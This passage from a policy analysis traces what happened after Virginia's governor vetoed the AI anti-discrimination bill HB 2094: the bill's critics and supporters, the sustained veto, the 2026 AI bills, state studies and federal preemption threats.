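Besides the Chamber, R Street and Chamber of Progress, several conservative groups opposed the bill. ALEC Action (2025) recommended Utah's lighter law, which lets startups test products under relaxed rules and holds the people who misuse a language model, rather than its original developer, responsible. After the veto, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP-VA Applauds Gov. Youngkin's Signatures, Vetoes on Key Legislation* praised Youngkin for stopping "unnecessary regulations". Public support from business is hard to find, although Ding wrote that legislators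 had drafted the bill with thorough industry input.

Some of the bill's critics wanted much stronger regulation. EPIC, the privacy group, had testified against it, and set out its objections the day after final passage in EPIC's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025):

- The bill covered only systems "specifically intended" to make consequential decisions, so companies could decide for themselves that it did not apply to them.
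- Its definition of "consumer" left out workers.
- Companies could withhold information that they considered confidential, proprietary or a security risk.
- It exempted whole industries, such as insurers and health care providers.
- It required companies to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination but did not prohibit it.
- A company that completed the required documents could avoid liability, and the bill restricted people's rights to sue companies that discriminated against them.

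Most of this is accurate, but the last point is overstated. The documents would have given a company only a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The bill gave people no new right to sue, but it preserved their existing claims.

Consumer Reports opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Among other changes, it wanted the bill to require developers to test whether their systems put protected groups at a disadvantage, and to ban the sale of systems that did so without justification. Consumer Reports and EPIC were both content with the veto. Kara Williams, a law fellow at EPIC, wrote in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that the group was "pleased" and urged other states not to repeat Virginia's mistakes. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told Pluribus News that legislators should set "their sights higher".

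Consumer advocates preferred no law to a weak one, probably in part because Virginia's laws influence other states. Pluribus News reported that Virginia's 2021 privacy law was the first to use an industry-approved framework that most of the 19 states with such laws have since followed. Consumer advocates consider that framework too friendly to industry. A weak AI law might have spread in the same way.

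The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI safeguards, supported HB 2094. Its co-founder Jai Jaisimha testified for Maldonado's bills. In the coalition's *Victory in Virginia* (2025), he praised a clause that would have let companies reuse an impact assessment made for a similar law elsewhere, reducing duplicate paperwork. After the veto, he hoped the legislature would take up the issue again.

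Maldonado said she was disappointed, and that her bill would have ensured that AI "could not be used to discriminate in Virginia". This overstates the bill's effect, since it required reasonable care and covered only some systems. She had described the drafting more modestly, as a balancing act between often "diametrically opposed" perspectives. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, denied that the veto showed a wider turn against regulation. He pointed to bills he considered strong that were still pending in California, Massachusetts and New York.

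### The vote to sustain the veto

Legislators returned to Richmond on April 2 to consider the governor's vetoes and amendments. An override needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, starting with the one where the bill began. The House sustained the veto of HB 2094 that day, according to VPAP, so the bill did not become law.

VPAP gives no tally, and FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025), which lists how each member voted on the bill, has no roll call for April 2. Courthouse News' *Virginia Democrats take aim at gun control vetoes during reconvene session* (2025) reported that House Democrats tried to override only 13 of the 157 vetoes and used those attempts to speak about gun control, voting rights and the minimum wage. HB 2094 was probably not among the 13, and the House probably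 let the veto stand without a recorded vote.

An attempt to override the veto would almost certainly have failed. The minimum-wage bill needed 64 House votes for an override that day, according to Plural Policy, and HB 2094 had never received more than 52. One of those 52 came from N. Baxter Ennis, a Republican who had voted against the bill on February 4. In the Senate, with all 40 members present, it would have needed 27 votes, six more than it had won in February.

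## What has Virginia done since the veto?

As of early December 2026, Virginia had not passed another bill like HB 2094. In November 2025, voters elected Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, to succeed Youngkin, and her party kept its majorities in both chambers. Democrats could now pass AI laws without facing a Republican veto. Within weeks, though, President Trump threatened to penalize states that regulated AI, and Virginia's legislature put off or dropped most of its AI bills.

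### A version for health care

In a November 14 interview with Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, Maldonado said she planned to bring back HB 2094 for the health care sector only, still with some form of impact assessment. She said that federal threats to block state AI laws had forced legislators to rethink their approach, and that she would focus first on disclosure and transparency. David Walton, a lawyer at the firm, thought bills like hers should survive a federal ban because they dealt with how companies use AI in areas such as employment, while the administration mainly worried about losing an AI race to China.

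She was also wary of two additions that would have strengthened a new bill. She said industry had too few people who could audit AI systems, so government and business would first have to build that capacity. On private lawsuits, she said "we have to be careful", and recalled that the last time Democrats had full control, they lost it after passing many laws quickly. She was more open to lawsuits over companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, when the user is a child.

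HB 2094 would have been an awkward starting point for a health care law because it exempted providers and insurers, and a bill that kept those exemptions would have covered very little. Maldonado did have some recent research to draw on. *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI* (Sarte, Jansson and Lesemann, 2025) reports that JCOTS had issued a short study of AI in health care that October.

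She apparently never filed the bill. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, an index of 29 Virginia AI bills from the 2026 session, lists two of hers: HB 635, on chatbots, and HB 668, on the use of AI by mental health providers. HB 668 is closer to what she had described, but it was much narrower than health care as a whole, and it failed.

### The 2026 session

The table shows what happened to the 2026 bills closest to HB 2094 and to the main AI bills that passed.

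| Bill | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HB 668 (Maldonado) | AI in mental health services | Failed |
| SB 586 (Salim) | Health insurers' use of AI | Put off to 2027 |
| HB 635 (Maldonado) | Companion chatbots | Put off to 2027 |
| SB 796 (Durant) | Companion chatbots and minors | Put off to 2027 |
| SB 365 (Pekarsky) | Disclosures by developers of AI models | Put off to 2027 |
| SB 585 (Salim) | Personalized algorithmic pricing | Failed |
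| HB 797 (Hayes), SB 384 (Williams Graves) | Independent verification of AI | Enacted as a study |
| HB 1186 (Rasoul), SB 394 (Pekarsky) | AI in schools | Enacted |

Many of the unsuccessful bills stopped in the House technology committee, which had narrowly approved HB 2094 a year earlier. According to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026), the committee's chair, Delegate Cliff Hayes, a Democrat from Chesapeake, required that any AI bill not conflict with the state's Consumer Data Protection Act, significantly affect the state budget, or endanger federal broadband money. Hayes also leads JCOTS, so he had a large say in which bills the House put off and how the legislature would study them.

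The third test was a response to an executive order that Trump signed on December 11, 2025. In it he threatened to withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws any Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) money they had left after paying for internet connections. Virginia's total allocation was close to $1.5 billion, and Hayes put the amount at stake at more than $800 million, according to Cardinal News (2026).

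Legislators disagreed about how serious the threat was. Maldonado had thought her chatbot bill was probably safe because the order let states regulate child safety. Then the White House warned Utah, a Republican state, over an AI bill that also dealt with child safety. Senator Saddam Salim, a Democrat from Fairfax, told VPM News in February that the concerns were real. By the spring, he told Cardinal News that his colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen" and that Virginia could have sued if it lost the money.

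Salim had a point, because Hayes had reasons for delay besides the money. He considered many of the bills premature and technically unsound, and told VPM News that it is "not always the greatest thing to be first". Spanberger was cautious too. Her office said it was working with sponsors to make AI bills fit her goal of making Virginia the top state for business, and to account for the risk to the broadband funds. Youngkin had also put business first, so a bill as broad as HB 2094 might have had trouble even with a Democratic governor.

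Salim's SB 586 came closest to covering the kind of decision HB 2094 addressed. It would have required health insurers to show how they use AI to manage claims and barred them from relying on AI alone to make decisions. It would have done more for patients whose insurer denies a claim than HB 2094, which exempted most insurers. The House committee postponed SB 586 on February 23.

### Chatbots and model disclosures

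Unlike HB 2094, Maldonado's HB 635 dealt specifically with companion chatbots. It would have prohibited a company from offering one in Virginia unless the chatbot was incapable of certain harmful actions. The company would also have had to tell users constantly that they were not talking to a human, and have a procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. Senator Tara Durant, a Republican from Fredericksburg, introduced SB 796, a similar bill focused on minors. It would have let people harmed by a violation, or their parents, sue the company. The House technology committee sent both bills to JCOTS for study.

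A separate bill, Senator Stella Pekarsky's SB 365, would have required developers of base AI models to disclose certain information in their terms of service, according to the summary in JCOTS's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026), part of the packet for the commission's May 6 meeting. The bill would also have limited the defenses available to a company accused of harming someone with AI, and created a fund to help agencies act against misuse, bias and workforce disruption.

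The mention of bias is the main link between SB 365 and HB 2094. SB 365's summary includes no impact assessments and no right to an explanation or an appeal. A rejected tenant would have learned nothing about her own case from the terms of service of a model she had probably never used. A Senate committee voted 14 to 0, with one abstention, to postpone the bill to 2027, according to PRIA's *Fostering Access, Innovation, and Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence Act; established*. The House version, HB 713, failed after an Appropriations subcommittee recommended on February 11 that legislators drop it, as the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation* shows.

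The AI bills that passed required little of private companies. HB 1186 and SB 394 direct the state education department to collect data on AI in schools and write guidance on it. Delegate Sam Rasoul, who sponsored the House version, said it fell far short of the mandate he wanted, as Kutner (2026) reported for the public radio service Radio IQ. Legislators also voted unanimously to have the state's consumer counsel address AI fraud and abuse.

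### A study of AI auditors

HB 797 and its Senate twin, SB 384, concerned independent verification organizations, outside bodies that would check AI models or applications against a set of safety standards. The bills' short titles still refer to a "framework" for such bodies, but the enacted text only requires a study of whether to create one. It was signed on April 8, 2026, according to BillTrack50.

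The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) told JCOTS to consider, among other things:

- how large the risks from AI used in Virginia are, and whether anyone can measure them
- which standards companies already follow, and how well the methods for checking them work
- what other states do, and what a Virginia framework would cost

If JCOTS favored a framework, it also had to consider whether the state could license the organizations and which agency would do it. Licensing might eventually ease the shortage of auditors that Maldonado had described. But the standards are for preventing "personal injury and property damage", and the act does not mention discrimination. An organization could certify a résumé scorer as safe in this sense without checking whether it screens out disabled applicants.

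JCOTS planned to contract with a university for the work. Its report was due on November 1, 2026, and the commission had scheduled its last meeting of the year for November 4. It is unclear whether the commission delivered the report on time.

Even this modest bill, HB 797, met opposition from Delegate Griffin, who told a House subcommittee that he would vote against it because fifty different sets of state rules would make the country less competitive in an AI arms race. He argued that states that added rules would lose investment and talent, and that Congress had already begun to set some limits. All Virginia News' *Virginia Delegate Opposes House Bill 797 on AI Over Competitiveness Fears* (2026) is dated November 12, 2026, but the hearing almost certainly took place the previous winter, because Griffin complained that ice had kept him from walking from his hotel that morning, and the bill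 was law by April. His objection has some force against HB 2094, which would have given companies selling in several states another set of duties, but little against HB 797 as enacted, which requires only a report.

### JLARC's report and the new task force

JLARC, the legislature's research and oversight agency, began a much broader study of AI. The commission approved the resolution for the study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Commonwealth* (2025), on December 16, 2025. The resolution lists "perpetuating discrimination and inequality" among the risks of AI. Most of the staff's seven tasks concerned the state's own use of AI, but staff also had to review other states' AI laws and identify areas outside government that might need regulation, which was the subject of HB 2094.

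JLARC presented its report on October 13, 2026, and found state government "falling short" in preparing for AI (Scott, 2026, *JLARC*). The state had unclear rules and had not yet given its agencies guidance on assessing AI's risks (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). HB 2094 would have required companies to do that kind of assessment. JLARC's findings weaken Youngkin's appeal to Executive Order 30 in his veto message, because JLARC criticized the IT agency he had told to write the standards.

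JLARC also called for more expertise in writing AI laws, according to *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI's use within state government* (Dickens, 2026). HB 2094, with its circular definitions, is a good example of why that expertise is needed.

Meanwhile, JCOTS was studying how to regulate fast-changing technology in general. Its 2026 work plan describes a cycle in which the state issues guidance, collects data on a rule's effects, and then revises the rule. Youngkin had dismissed HB 2094 as too rigid, and that objection would be harder to make against a law built on this cycle.

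Spanberger set up her own AI task force on September 18, 2026, through Executive Order 22. Its subjects include workers who lose their jobs to AI, according to *Virginia's New AI Task Force Should Address How Much Authority* (Tsipursky, 2026). Tsipursky, a behavioral scientist, urged the task force to consider how much an AI agent may do before a human has to approve, a question similar to one raised by HB 2094's disputed test of human involvement. Spanberger also wrote to Congress in September to ask for national rules, as Henrico Citizen reported in *Spanberger presses Congress for AI guardrails as states forge ahead*.

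### Colorado and Washington

HB 2094 was modeled on the Colorado AI Act, which never took effect. In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and the state repealed it in May 2026. If Youngkin had signed HB 2094 and Virginia had not delayed it too, Virginia would have begun enforcing a variant of Colorado's act weeks after the repeal. The bill's supporters could no longer have cited Colorado as another state trying the same approach.

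Federal efforts to stop such laws began soon after the veto. In May 2025 Congress considered a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Virginia's Senate majority leader, Scott Surovell, called it "crazy" (WVTF, 2025), and Maldonado called it "reckless and irresponsible" in Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). The Senate removed it from the budget bill that July. Trump's December order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Besides the broadband threat, it calls for a federal task force to challenge state laws in court and a study to identify laws that, among other faults, make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The administration could have made that charge against HB 2094, since a developer might have to adjust a model's scores to avoid discriminatory results. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework to override conflicting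 state laws, but by about August none had cleared a committee in either chamber, according to The Center Square. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that the dispute over state laws could block federal legislation altogether. Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, is backing a privacy bill that would require companies to disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions, which was one of HB 2094's aims. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, is sponsoring a bill to repeal Trump's order, according to his office's *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*.

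### Plans for 2027

On the day JLARC presented its report, Hayes said that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027 (Kutner 2026, *Delegate*). Several legislators from Southwest Virginia told Dickens that they also expected action. Hayes had made a similar promise in May, when he specifically mentioned rules on young people's use of chatbots.

Chatbots are the most likely subject of new rules. JCOTS published a report on them in 2026, which its chief policy analyst, Kira Allmann, discussed with Hendrix (2026) in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*. *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots* (Thompson, 2026) reports that lawmakers approved priorities for regulating chatbots in early October, with a focus on child safety, parental controls and mental health. The politics are also easier than for HB 2094. Durant, a Republican, sponsored one of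 the chatbot bills, and Trump's order makes an exception for child safety. Even Youngkin's AI Task Force, which warned against onerous rules, accepted the need to protect children.

The legislature has made less progress on algorithmic discrimination. Of the bills that committees carried over to 2027, HB 635 and SB 796 deal with chatbots, and SB 365 deals mainly with disclosures about AI models. Only SB 586 deals directly with decisions about individuals, and it applies only to health insurers. None of the four would impose new duties on landlords or employers who let software reject applicants.
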